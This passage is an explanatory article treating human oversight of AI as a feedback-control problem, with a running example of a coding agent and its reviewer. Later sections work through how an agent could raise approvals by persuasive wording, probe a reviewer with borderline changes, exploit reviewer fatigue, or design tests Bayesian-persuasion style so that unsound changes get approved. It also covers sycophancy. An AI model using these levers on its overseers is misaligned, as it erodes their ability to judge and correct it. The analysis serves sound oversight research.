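# Human oversight of AI as a control problem: how an AI can account for its effect on human decisions

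## Oversight as a feedback loop between a person and an AI

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring what the system does, checking its output, and stepping in to change or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises this as a requirement that the people in charge be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, avoid relying on them too heavily, and override or reverse what the system has done.

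A person overseeing an AI influences what it does, and the AI's messages, requests and results change what the person knows, expects and decides next. The two form a coupled system, in which each one's state changes in response to what the other does. Engineers have studied such systems for decades in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering things that change over time. Control theory provides a precise way to describe an AI's effect on its overseer.

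For example, an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step work with tools) might maintain the code behind an online shop. It writes a change and submits it to a human reviewer with a short description and a list of the tests that passed. The reviewer either approves the change, which then goes live, or rejects it, usually with a comment that explains why. Then the agent submits its next change. The reviewer is the overseer, the person who can approve, correct or stop what the AI does. Often the reviewer is also the person who gave the agent the job. Developers now design agents to ask their users for approval in the middle of a task, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that this makes the distinction between user and overseer less clear.

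### In, on and over the loop

The reviewer's job can take several standard forms. A human in the loop must approve each change before it goes live. A human on the loop lets changes go live by default, monitors them, and intervenes in exceptional cases. A human over the loop sets goals and limits, such as keeping the pages fast and never touching the card-payment code. This person reviews weekly totals, such as how many changes the engineers had to undo, rather than individual changes.

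The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are vague, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process yields decisions by itself and the person can prevent, modify or override those decisions. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. If the reviewer goes to lunch, a gate holds the agent's changes in a queue, while a switch lets them all go live. An influential older scale of automation puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels, level 5 (the computer acts if the human approves) and level 6 (the human has a limited time to veto). Baum and Laux object that the scale makes the move between them look like one more step in machine authority, when the person's causal role has changed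 in kind.

They have no separate class for the person over the loop. They count both setting bounds in advance and reading the logs afterwards as being on the loop. Neither can stop the change that is going live now, and a Friday review of the totals, for example, can only alter what the agent does next week.

Baum and Laux also reserve the word "overseer" for someone on the loop who is prepared and well placed to intervene. They exclude a person who must click "approve" for every item, because that person is a working part of the process and may rubber-stamp the items. This is a fair warning about approval buttons, but the wider everyday usage is more convenient for a control analysis, since people in both roles act on the AI and know it mainly through what it shows them.

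One person can hold several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as an outer loop around an inner loop of work. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool works in the inner loop, and also works in the outer loop by watching the tool for false alarms and missed findings. A safety officer also oversees the tool by looking for patterns across many cases, and a committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients. The software reviewer's approvals also serve several purposes. They catch unintended harm and authorise consequential acts, and developers may use them as training data for the next model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces these purposes to separate histories in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

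### The vocabulary of control

A thermostat illustrates most of the terms. The state of a system is everything about it that affects what happens next. For a heated room, it consists of the temperature and whether the window is open. An action is a move that can change the state, here switching the heater on or off. An observation is the part of the state that the decision-maker detects. The thermostat detects the temperature at its spot on the wall but not whether the window is open. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation, such as "heat below 19 degrees". Feedback occurs when the results of one action affect the next. The heater warms the room, which changes the thermostat's reading and therefore whether it switches the heater on or off.

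That is a closed loop. If the heater runs on a timer instead, the loop is open. The heater still warms the room, but the room's temperature no longer affects the heater, so nothing corrects for the window. Similarly, a reviewer keeps the loop closed by reading each change and deciding based on what it contains. If the reviewer clicks "approve" forty times at five o'clock without reading, the loop is open, even though the button and the log look the same as before.

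Feedback can hold a system steady against unforeseen disturbances, but it can also cause oscillation or runaway change, and it makes cause and effect harder to trace. Suppose that over a month the reviewer has started approving faster and the agent's descriptions have become shorter. The shorter descriptions may have sped up the reviews, the quick approvals, fed back to the agent, may have favoured short descriptions, or the two effects may have reinforced each other. Studying only the reviewer or only the agent will not show which explanation is right.

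### Three states and three equations

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the pair a general mathematical form. They treat the interaction as a game, in the technical sense of a process whose course depends on the choices of more than one party. Three things change as it goes on: the state of the world, $s$; the human's internal state, $z^{H}$, which holds the person's current beliefs and intentions; and the AI's internal state, $z^{AI}$, which holds its current representation of the whole interaction. Time moves in steps. At step $t$ the human takes an action $a^{H}_t$, the AI takes an action $a^{AI}_t$, and the three states move to new values:

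$$s_{t+1} = f^{s}(s_t,\; a^{AI}_t,\; a^{H}_t)$$

$$z^{H}_{t+1} = f^{H}(z^{H}_t,\; a^{AI}_t,\; a^{H}_t,\; o^{H}_t)$$

$$z^{AI}_{t+1} = f^{AI}(z^{AI}_t,\; a^{AI}_t,\; a^{H}_t,\; o^{AI}_t)$$

Each $f$ is a rule that computes the next value from the present ones. The $o$ terms are observations, which are what each party takes in from the world outside the exchange. Two policies complete the model, $a^{H} = \pi^{H}(z^{H})$ and $a^{AI} = \pi^{AI}(z^{AI})$. Each party therefore acts on its own internal picture, and the true state of the world affects its choices only through that picture.

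| Symbol | Meaning | In the code review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s$ | State of the world | The code now live, the bugs hidden in it, customers' orders |
| $z^{H}$ | The human's internal state | What the reviewer believes about the code, how far they trust the agent, what they mean to finish today |
| $z^{AI}$ | The AI's internal state | The agent's encoding of its instructions, the files it has opened, and past proposals and verdicts |
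| $a^{AI}$ | The AI's action | A proposed change with its description, or a question to the reviewer |
| $a^{H}$ | The human's action | Approve, reject, comment, switch the agent off |
| $o^{H}$ | The human's observation | An error alarm, a customer's complaint, a colleague's remark |
| $o^{AI}$ | The AI's observation | Test results, server logs |
| $\pi^{H}$ | The human's policy | The reviewer's habits, such as reading payment code closely and skimming the rest |
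| $\pi^{AI}$ | The AI's policy | The trained model that turns the agent's internal state into its next proposal |
| $f^{s}$ | How the world changes | What happens in the shop when a change goes live |
| $f^{H}$ | How the human changes | How reading, approving and hearing of faults alter the reviewer's beliefs and trust |
| $f^{AI}$ | How the AI's state changes | How the agent's picture updates after a verdict or a test |

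For example, at step 1 the agent submits an edit to the discount code and describes it as a tidy-up. The proposal enters the reviewer's state through $f^{H}$. At step 2 the reviewer, who has seen thirty harmless tidy-ups from this agent, approves it. The new code goes live through $f^{s}$, along with any bug it contains, and the agent's record gains an approval through $f^{AI}$. The reviewer's state also changes, because they now count thirty-one harmless tidy-ups, even if this one contains a bug. If a customer complains two days later that the discounts have stopped working, the complaint arrives as $o^{H}$, too late to inform the approval.

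Neither party sees the whole loop, a condition that control theorists call partial observability. The agent has no access to $z^{H}$ or to the policy $\pi^{H}$, and in general it does not know the rules $f^{s}$ and $f^{H}$ either, so it can only estimate them. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore treat $z^{AI}$ as representing all the states of the world and of the reviewer that fit what the agent has registered so far. For example, a quick approval fits a reviewer who never opened the change as well as it fits one who read it and liked it.

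The reviewer sees the AI's proposals and descriptions but not the internal state that produced them. Control engineers call this output feedback. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a user who can enter a prompt or a correction and read some feature of the reply, but has no direct access to anything in between. The paper ranks this as the hardest level at which to govern a generative model, because engineers who work on the model's inner layers can measure and adjust the relevant states directly. Some of $s$ is also hidden from both the reviewer and the AI, such as a bug that no customer has yet triggered.

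Representing the reviewer's whole mental state with a single symbol is coarse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) splits it into beliefs and preferences, and adds a separate variable for how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input. In the code review, the split separates convincing the reviewer that a change is safe from making the reviewer care less about safety, and the extra variable separates the change itself from the sentence describing it. The equations specify only which variables may depend on which others. Nobody has a formula for $f^{H}$, and this is much of what makes the approach difficult.

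### Why judging outputs one at a time can miss harm

In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac saw fine-tuning as the main way of making language models safer. Fine-tuning is further training that brings a model's outputs more in line with examples or ratings that people supply. Bajcsy and Fisac object that the consequences of an output cannot be determined without considering the person who receives it.

1. What an output leads to depends on what the person does in response.
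2. What the person does depends on the person's internal state at the time.
3. Earlier outputs helped to shape that state.
4. So what an output leads to depends partly on the outputs before it, and a check that scores each output by itself can pass every item in a series that does harm as a whole.

In the equations, premise 1 is the $a^{H}$ inside $f^{s}$, premise 2 is the policy $\pi^{H}$, and premise 3 is the $a^{AI}$ inside $f^{H}$. "Harm" also has a definite meaning, based on Bajcsy and Fisac's distinction between what people value, which an AI should pursue as far as it can, and what people need, which it must never violate. They define safety as the satisfaction of critical needs at all times. For the shop, fast pages are a value, while keeping customers' card numbers from leaking is a need.

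One illustration is a self-driving car travelling fast toward stopped traffic. At 30 metres per second, a car whose brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second needs 75 metres to stop. If the last stationary vehicle is 90 metres ahead, braking now leaves 15 metres to spare. After one more second at the same speed, only 60 metres remain and braking can no longer prevent a crash, even though the car has not touched anything yet. A check for whether a collision is under way would be right at every instant, but it would give no warning while the car could still stop. Engineers therefore build safety filters, which check whether the car still has some course of action that avoids the crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tries the same logic on software agents, including one that has to keep a shopping cart under budget.

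In the other illustration, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. The instruction is harmless in itself, but the child takes a metal bowl and, some steps later, puts it in the microwave. The car's path from a bad decision to a crash was determined by physics, whereas here the danger depends on what the child does, and so on which bowls are within reach and whether the child knows not to microwave metal. The chatbot doesn't know either of these things. A reply that specifies a microwave-safe bowl works for every child the chatbot might be talking to.

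Bajcsy and Fisac also gave GPT-4, then a leading model, a transcript of a similar exchange about popcorn and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 identified several hazards, including the unspecified bowl. They offer this as anecdotal evidence that models can recognise everyday dangers. GPT-4 judged the exchange as a whole, and nobody compared its answer with that of a judge who saw one line at a time.

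The bowl example supports premises 1 and 2 better than premise 3, because the child's beliefs hardly change over the conversation. The reviewer example supports premise 3 better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one change in a hundred contains a serious flaw, and that the reviewer at first reads 90 per cent of each change and so catches nine flaws in ten. Suppose too that after every uneventful approval the reviewer reads a tenth less than before. After $n$ such approvals the reviewer reads a fraction $0.9 \times 0.9^{n}$ of each change, or about 0.11 when $n = 20$. The chance that a change contains a flaw the reviewer misses has then risen from 0.1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, although the agent's work has not got any worse. A tester who graded each change separately would correctly find the twenty-first as good as the first.

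The strength of this argument depends mostly on premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny wherever a person's decision comes between an output and its result. They matter less as the person moves from in the loop to over it, because fewer results then depend on a person's decision. Premise 3 is an empirical matter of degree. If the reviewer's reading fell by a hundredth after each approval instead of a tenth, it would still be at about 74 per cent after twenty changes, and item-by-item checks would be much less misleading. If outputs affect people only slightly, or the effect is gone by the next day, the loop can mostly be ignored.

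A defender of single-output checks could also propose a smarter judge, who reads "take a bowl," imagines the microwave, and rejects the sentence. That would work, but such a judge is already predicting what the person will do next, so the remaining disagreement is over how far ahead to look and what model of the person to use. None of the premises involves an AI with bad aims, and the agent in the example only submits good work.

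### Who steers whom

Both parties' actions appear on the right-hand side of all three equations, so each party influences the other. Nothing in the equations identifies either party as the overseer. The reviewer differs from the AI in the actions available to them, which include rejection and the off switch.

The person steers the AI through approvals, comments and instructions, but these give less control than they seem to. Amo Alonso and Pavone report a test of how far written corrections could change the formality of a model's prose. With the small model Gemma3-4B, five turns of feedback could reliably reach barely half of the possible range, whichever corrections the user chose. A larger model may well follow corrections better, but overseers should measure how well they can correct a model before relying on that ability.

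In the other direction, the agent steers the reviewer through what it proposes, how it orders and describes its proposals, and when it stops to ask. It can do this without planning to. Bajcsy and Fisac point to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, which emerges unintentionally because training rewards replies that users like. Baum and Laux imagine a subtler case, in which a clinician supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. Over time, the system's alerts change the clinician's sense of what a dangerous course of illness looks like, and the change persists even when the clinician overrides an alert. Nobody has misled the clinician, who may have become better at the job, but a person who has learned to perceive risk as the system does is less able to notice what it misses.

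The person is also a controller with their own goals. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) draws on perceptual control theory, the psychologist William Powers's theory that people act to keep their perceptions where they want them. A reviewer who decides when to intervene by the number of open error alarms will relax when the alarms stop, whether the code has improved or the agent has changed the alarm threshold. An AI's action can affect the person in this way whether or not the AI chose it for that effect.

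Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in animals and machines, had already described both directions in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He insisted that "human action is a feedback action" and argued that the power to stop a machine is not enough if the person lacks the information to know when to use it. He compared such a person to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the limbs send back no sense of position. The problem is worse when the machine works quickly. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. On the reverse direction, Wiener wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. His example was slavery in the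 ancient world, where a clever Greek slave must often have dominated the actions of a less intelligent Roman master.

Engineers meanwhile encountered the problem in power plants and cockpits, and called it supervisory control. A person sets the starting conditions for a computer, monitors it and adjusts it from time to time, while the computer runs the process itself. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) write that earlier research on manual control showed that human and machine are "essentially coupled and cannot be analyzed separately". They add that a supervisory system can never be a completely closed loop, because the human must remain able to set new subgoals. In 2026 researchers applied these ideas to the AI itself. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a generative model as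 nested dynamical systems, from the single token (a word or piece of a word) up to the exchange with a user. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyzes how memory, learning and tool use alter a feedback loop that contains an AI agent.

There are three main doubts about this approach. First, people are hard to model, and Bajcsy and Fisac themselves list safety guarantees that rest on general, context-aware predictions of human behaviour as an open problem. Second, they warn that malicious or reckless developers could use a good model of how people respond to manipulate users' decisions. Third, people are unreliable controllers. Sheridan and Hennessy judge that supervisory control depends on human decision-making and is vulnerable to its errors.

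## How an AI can predict a person's decisions

The coding agent needs a human model to predict the reviewer's verdict. A human model is an explicit or learned prediction of what a person will believe or do next. In the equations above, it stands in for the reviewer's hidden policy $\pi^{H}$ and sometimes also for $f^{H}$, the rule for how the reviewer's beliefs change.

### Rational and nearly rational people

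The simplest human model assumes that a person is perfectly rational and always takes the action that best serves their goals. If the person and the machine also share a goal, and both know it, the machine can compute the best joint plan and carry out its own part. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a test of this idea in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a simulated robot. One version kept to its original plan, and another recomputed the joint plan every time the person reached a target. Teams finished significantly faster with the robot that replanned. People tend to depart from the ideal plan from the first step, so the model's predictions were often wrong, but frequent replanning made up for much of the error.

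It is harder to assume that people are perfectly rational when their goals differ from the machine's. A fully rational driver in the next lane would anticipate the autonomous car's plan while the car anticipated the driver's, which makes the interaction a game. Dragan gives three reasons not to model people this way: solving such games is computationally intractable; the games have many equilibria (stable pairs of strategies), and the machine cannot tell which one the person is playing; and people do not make everyday decisions by solving games.

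Roboticists therefore weakened the assumption. In a myopic model, the person does whatever looks best right now. Someone taking a mug from a robot will use the most comfortable grip, even if it forces an awkward twist when they put the mug on a shelf. A robot with this model holds out the mug so that the most comfortable grip also works for putting it on the shelf. In a best-response model, the person treats the robot's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it.

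Another weakening allows for mistakes. A noisily rational chooser, also called a Boltzmann chooser, picks better options more often than worse ones. The probability of each option is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the value the person sees in it. For a reviewer who can only approve or reject, this gives

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{e^{\beta U_{\text{approve}}}}{e^{\beta U_{\text{approve}}} + e^{\beta U_{\text{reject}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

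Here $d$ is the perceived advantage of approving, $U_{\text{approve}} - U_{\text{reject}}$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the reviewer's choice follows it. At $\beta = 0$ the reviewer is equally likely to approve or reject, and as $\beta$ grows the reviewer approaches perfect rationality.

With $\beta = 1$ and $d = 2$, the probability of approval is 0.88. If the agent adds a sentence to its description that raises $d$ to 3, the probability rises to 0.95, a gain of about 7 percentage points. For an undecided reviewer, with $d = 0$, the same sentence raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a gain of 23 points. A persuasive message therefore gains the most approvals where the reviewer is most in doubt, which is also where independent judgement matters most. The formula gives the same result whether the sentence reports a relevant test or glosses over a failed one. Persuasion experiments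 are needed to measure how much real messages influence people.

The agent can also use the formula in reverse to infer the reviewer's priorities. Suppose a quick untested fix has $d = 2$ if the reviewer cares mainly about speed and $d = -1$ if the reviewer cares mainly about safety, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The probability of approval is 0.88 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. After one approval, the agent should assign a probability of $0.88/(0.88 + 0.27)$, or about 77 per cent, to the reviewer caring mainly about speed. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general method of inferring goals that would explain people's behaviour.

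The method can estimate only the product $\beta d$ from approvals, not $\beta$ and $d$ separately. A reviewer who approves 88 per cent of such fixes may see an advantage of 2 and have $\beta = 1$, or may see an advantage of 4 and have $\beta = 0.5$.

### Planning through the person's reaction

An AI that can predict how people will react to its actions can use those predictions to choose what to do. Self-driving cars provided an early demonstration. Designers had usually made them predict where other drivers would go and then keep out of the way, and Dragan notes that such cars could fail to merge onto a highway at all. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) objected in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that other drivers respond to what the car does, and they built a planner that accounted for those responses.

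They first recorded people driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what those drivers wanted. The car then assumed that a driver would make the best reply, given those wants, to the car's next few moves. If $u_R$ is the car's plan, $u_H^{*}(u_R)$ the driver's best reply and $R_R$ the car's total reward, a small change of plan alters the reward by

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^{*}}{\partial u_R}$$

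The product at the end is the part of the effect that occurs through the driver's reaction. A car that treats drivers as moving obstacles effectively sets this product to zero.

Ten licensed drivers then shared the simulated road with the car. In the control condition, the car was rewarded only for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, it was also rewarded for having a chosen effect on the driver. The car slowed drivers down by merging in front of them, shifted them sideways by blocking two lanes, and got them to cross an intersection first by backing up slightly. All these effects were statistically significant. The manoeuvres came from the optimisation and were not explicitly programmed. Merging in front of a driver also emerged when the car was optimising only to reach its own goal faster.

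The study was small, the simulator was simple, and the car assumed every driver had the same preferences. People did not react exactly as the model predicted, but they moved in the intended direction, so a rough model of people was enough to steer them. In a later version, described in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inched into an intersection to find out whether the other driver would yield. This worked significantly better than passive observation. A coding agent could similarly submit a borderline change to find out how strict a new reviewer is.

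### A person with a mistaken picture

The 2016 planner assumed that drivers correctly foresaw the car's next moves. Overseers often have a less accurate picture. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) models a person who chooses sensibly based on a mistaken view of how the world works, including what the AI's actions will lead to. The AI and the person want the same outcomes, but they assign different probabilities to what happens next, $\mu_1$ for the AI and $\mu_2$ for the person. The paper assumes that the AI's probabilities are correct. The AI commits to a policy, and the person responds in the way that looks best under $\mu_2$.

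Dimitrakakis and colleagues measure the influence of party $i$ in state $s$ by how far $i$ can shift the probabilities of the next state by changing only its own action, as party $j$ models it:

$$I_{i,j}(s) = \max_{a_{-i}}\; \max_{a_i,\, a_i'} \left\lVert \mu_j(\cdot \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \mu_j(\cdot \mid s, a_i', a_{-i}) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are two actions open to $i$, $a_{-i}$ is the other party's action, and the double bars add up the differences in probability over all possible next states. Suppose the agent can submit either of two versions of a change, one that leaves the shop working with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.90. The probabilities of "working" and "broken" each differ by 0.09, so the agent's actual influence is 0.18. If the reviewer believes the versions are equally safe, the perceived influence is zero. This quantity measures power over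 events, whereas influence on a person is a change in the person's beliefs, preferences or choices relative to what would have happened had the AI done nothing.

An AI that ignores the disagreement, and plans as if the person shared its model, loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best joint plan. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before, and the norm is now the largest disagreement over any situation and pair of actions. The bound is very loose. At $\gamma = 0.95$ it equals 760 times the disagreement, while rewards between 0 and 1 per step can add up to only about 20. It is informative only if the two models differ by less than about 0.026.

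The simulations are more useful. In one, a driver shares control of a car with an AI, can override it by accepting a penalty, and overestimates the risk of accidents. An AI that knew about this error did considerably better than one that assumed the driver judged the risks correctly. When the penalty was small, the AI that assumed correct judgment did worse than if the driver's mistaken model had controlled everything, because the driver kept overriding it and incurring the penalty. A second simulation, about gathering food and maintaining a shelter, gave similar results.

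Performance also approached the joint optimum as the penalty for overriding the AI increased. This finding is awkward for oversight, but it depends on the simulations being set up so that the AI was right. When the reviewer is right and the AI is wrong, a high penalty makes the AI's mistakes less likely to be corrected. The simulations also gave the AI the person's exact model, which a real AI would have to estimate.

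### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

Dimitrakakis and colleagues also gave the AI the person's goal. An AI that has to infer both goals and mistakes cannot identify the goals from behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function $R$, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which contains all the person's biases and limitations and turns the reward function into behaviour. A pair is compatible with the person's observed policy $\pi$, which is what they do in each situation, if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function has some planner that makes the pair compatible, so even knowing the complete policy does not rule out any reward function.

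For example, take a reviewer who reads carefully in the morning and skims after five o'clock. At least four explanations fit:

- The reviewer wants safe code and gets tired.
- The reviewer is perfectly rational and values exactly this pattern, reading in the morning and skimming in the evening.
- The reviewer wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The reviewer has the opposite of the tired reviewer's preferences, and pursues them exactly backwards.

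All four predict the same verdicts, but they call for different kinds of help. A warning about fatigue would suit only the tired reviewer.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since any compatible pair generates $\pi$ in one short step, no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The perfectly rational reviewer and the creature of routine need only a short addition to $\pi$, so they are among the simplest explanations. The backwards reviewer differs from the tired one by only two changes of sign, so simplicity cannot separate them either. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is substantially more complex, because it must specify how each bias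 works and how strong it is.

None of this prevents prediction, because the theorem assumes an AI that already predicts the person perfectly. The problem arises when the AI uses its predictions to decide what the person would want. If an advertiser's system shows people manipulative adverts and they buy the product, one explanation consistent with their behaviour is that they really like it. Similarly, an agent that wears down a reviewer could conclude that the reviewer really likes what they approved.

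Separating preferences from mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people plausibly want or what counts as an error. Noisy rationality is one of these. A positive $\beta$ rules out the backwards reviewer, but an AI using this model treats errors as random and so misreads systematic ones. It would take the evening skimming as evidence that the reviewer cares less about safety after five. Some researchers instead build in specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the preferences. An AI could also look at how the person reaches a decision. A poker player who calculates the odds from the cards probably wants to win, but this helps only if the observer knows what the steps in the calculation mean. Asking the reviewer may not settle the matter, because people's accounts of their own values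 can change with the order of the questions. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions.

### Models learned from people's choices

In the models described so far, $d$, $\beta$ and $\mu_2$ are explicit quantities that a programmer can read and change. A neural network trained to predict choices may instead form a model of the person implicitly, in its internal activity. Bajcsy and Fisac allow for either a pipeline that estimates the person's state and then predicts an action, or a single network that predicts the action directly.

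*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an AI can model a person implicitly. The researchers collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did several tasks, such as gambling or dividing money. They then trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. Probes, which are simple readouts of a network's internal activity, suggested that the trained model represented individual tendencies that carry over between tasks. Its predictive advantage also depended on being given the right person's choices.

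The gains were modest. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the choices people made. When people's choices on learning tasks with uncertain payoffs were predicted from another task of the same type, the score was 0.799, compared with 0.847 for an earlier model trained on pooled data. If the score is an average over single choices, the actual choice was given a probability of about 45 per cent instead of 43. Two small untrained models did much worse when they reasoned before answering.

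Chiron, a language model adapted to predict human behaviour, falls between the two designs. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained it to output scores for 109 psychological traits along with its predictions. When they replaced three disorganised habits in a person's notes with organised ones, the conscientiousness score rose from -0.33 to 0.89, and the predicted liking for maintaining employee records rose from 2.26 to 4.35 out of 5. An auditor could read scores like these, but the network may also use other information to make its predictions.

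In the main test of individual prediction, each model saw part of a person's record and predicted withheld answers, mostly to questionnaires. Chiron averaged 50.4 per cent accuracy across 29 domains, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged between 39.3 and 41.8 per cent. In four domains that were not part of Chiron's prediction training, its accuracy fell to 39.1 per cent, but it still outscored the other models.

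### Language models prompted to simulate people

Without special training, a general-purpose language model can also simulate a person if its prompt includes that person's profile or past answers. In 2025, Toubia and colleagues built such "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans from more than 500 answers each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins predicted withheld answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy. That is about 88 per cent of the rate at which people gave the same answer when asked again.

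Such figures can overstate how much information a model has about the individual. Wang and colleagues used the same twins to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies, and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. Shuffling the simulated answers among the participants would leave every average unchanged but destroy all the information about individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to what people in general would answer. The problem is worse for a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of changes, because a model that always predicts "approve" is right 95 per cent of the time but never identifies a change the reviewer will reject.

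More context does not always improve an AI's predictions. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1, an older model, predicted people's choices when those choices were prone to well-known biases. Given a person's demographic details but no earlier conversation, the model predicted 43.2 per cent of choices correctly. Adding the earlier conversation lowered accuracy from 46.7 to 44.4 per cent on one problem where the wording of the options matters, and left it at 63.6 per cent on another, though the samples were small.

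Accuracy also varies by subject. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure an LLM's knowledge of a domain by how much data from that domain a conventional machine-learning model would need to predict as accurately. The amount was large for some economic variables in a long-running American survey of household income and much smaller for others. A coding agent predicting the verdicts of one reviewer, after seeing hundreds of them, has a narrower task than these models, so developers would need to test how well it predicts that reviewer's rejections.

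To plan actions that depend on a person's reaction, an AI must also predict how the person's choice would change if the AI acted differently. Ye and colleagues come closest to testing this, with simulations of 15 social science experiments that Chiron had not trained on. The comparison models predicted the direction of the effect correctly about four times in five, but were much worse at predicting its size. Measured as the difference between groups in standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large, the average error was between 1.25 and 3.9 for the three frontier models and 0.22 for Chiron. Ye and colleagues attribute the larger errors to simulated participants who are too much alike. An AI relying on such simulations would often predict correctly which wording makes approval more likely, but badly misjudge by how much. The experiments tested only prediction. Unlike the car,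 which chose its manoeuvres to suit the driver, the models did not have to choose a message to suit a particular person's beliefs.

### Predicting a set of responses

With errors this large, planning around only the most likely response is risky. Bajcsy and Fisac propose that the AI instead predict a set, $\hat{A}^{H}(z^{AI})$, of every action the person might plausibly take given what the AI knows. At its widest, the set contains everything the person could do. Designers can narrow it, for instance by excluding harmful actions whose consequences the person understands.

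The agent's plans can depend heavily on how probable a response must be to be included in the set. Suppose the agent includes any response with a probability of at least 5 per cent. For the Boltzmann reviewer with $\beta = 1$, rejection has a probability of 12 per cent at $d = 2$ and is included. At $d = 3$ it has a probability of 4.7 per cent and is excluded, so one persuasive sentence that raises $d$ from 2 to 3 would be enough for the agent to stop preparing for rejection.

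Engineers have derived such sets from hand-written limits, planning models and recorded behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest also sampling varied responses from a language model. However, Ye and colleagues found that simulated people answer too much alike, which makes the resulting set too narrow. In one experiment, each of the three frontier models produced no variation among its simulated participants in some conditions.

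Any safety guarantee based on the set fails if the person does something outside it, which is a reason to make the set wide. But a wider set also makes the AI more cautious. Bajcsy and Fisac note that pessimistic sets have often made automated systems too conservative even in ordinary interactions. The problem is worse if the AI plans for the worst response in the set. For example, if a serious bug must never go live and the set includes the person approving a change without reading it, the agent can submit only changes that it already knows to be harmless.

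## How an AI's actions change what people believe and approve

The coding agent can change the reviewer's verdict without changing the code. It chooses the wording, order and timing of its requests, and it may also choose which test results to report and what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. It can leave the reviewer fewer choices by acting before it asks, and over months its behaviour can change how much the reviewer trusts it. The agent can't avoid most of these choices, since every description has to begin with something. They amount to manipulation only in some cases, because definitions of manipulation also depend, to differing degrees, on whether the influence is incentivised, intended, covert and harmful.

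### Selecting true information

An agent can influence a reviewer without saying anything false, by choosing which facts the reviewer learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, calculated how much someone can gain this way when the listener reasons perfectly. In their example, a prosecutor who wants convictions decides which forensic tests to order and must report the results in full. The judge knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor chooses tests to win convictions, but still convicts 60 per cent of them.

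The same numbers work for code review. Suppose that 30 per cent of the agent's hard changes are sound, that the agent wants as many approvals as possible, and that the reviewer knows this. The reviewer gains 1 by approving a sound change, loses 1 by approving an unsound one, and gets 0 by rejecting. Approval is then worthwhile if the change has at least a 50 per cent chance of being sound. (At exactly 50 per cent the reviewer is indifferent, and the model assumes approval.)

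If the agent reports nothing, the reviewer rejects everything. If it reveals which changes are sound, the reviewer approves 30 out of 100 and gains 0.3 per change on average. But suppose the agent instead adopts a set of tests that every sound change passes and that 3/7 of the unsound ones also pass. It runs the tests on every change and flags those that pass as "good". Out of 100 changes, it flags all 30 sound ones and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. For a flagged change, the reviewer correctly calculates

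$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

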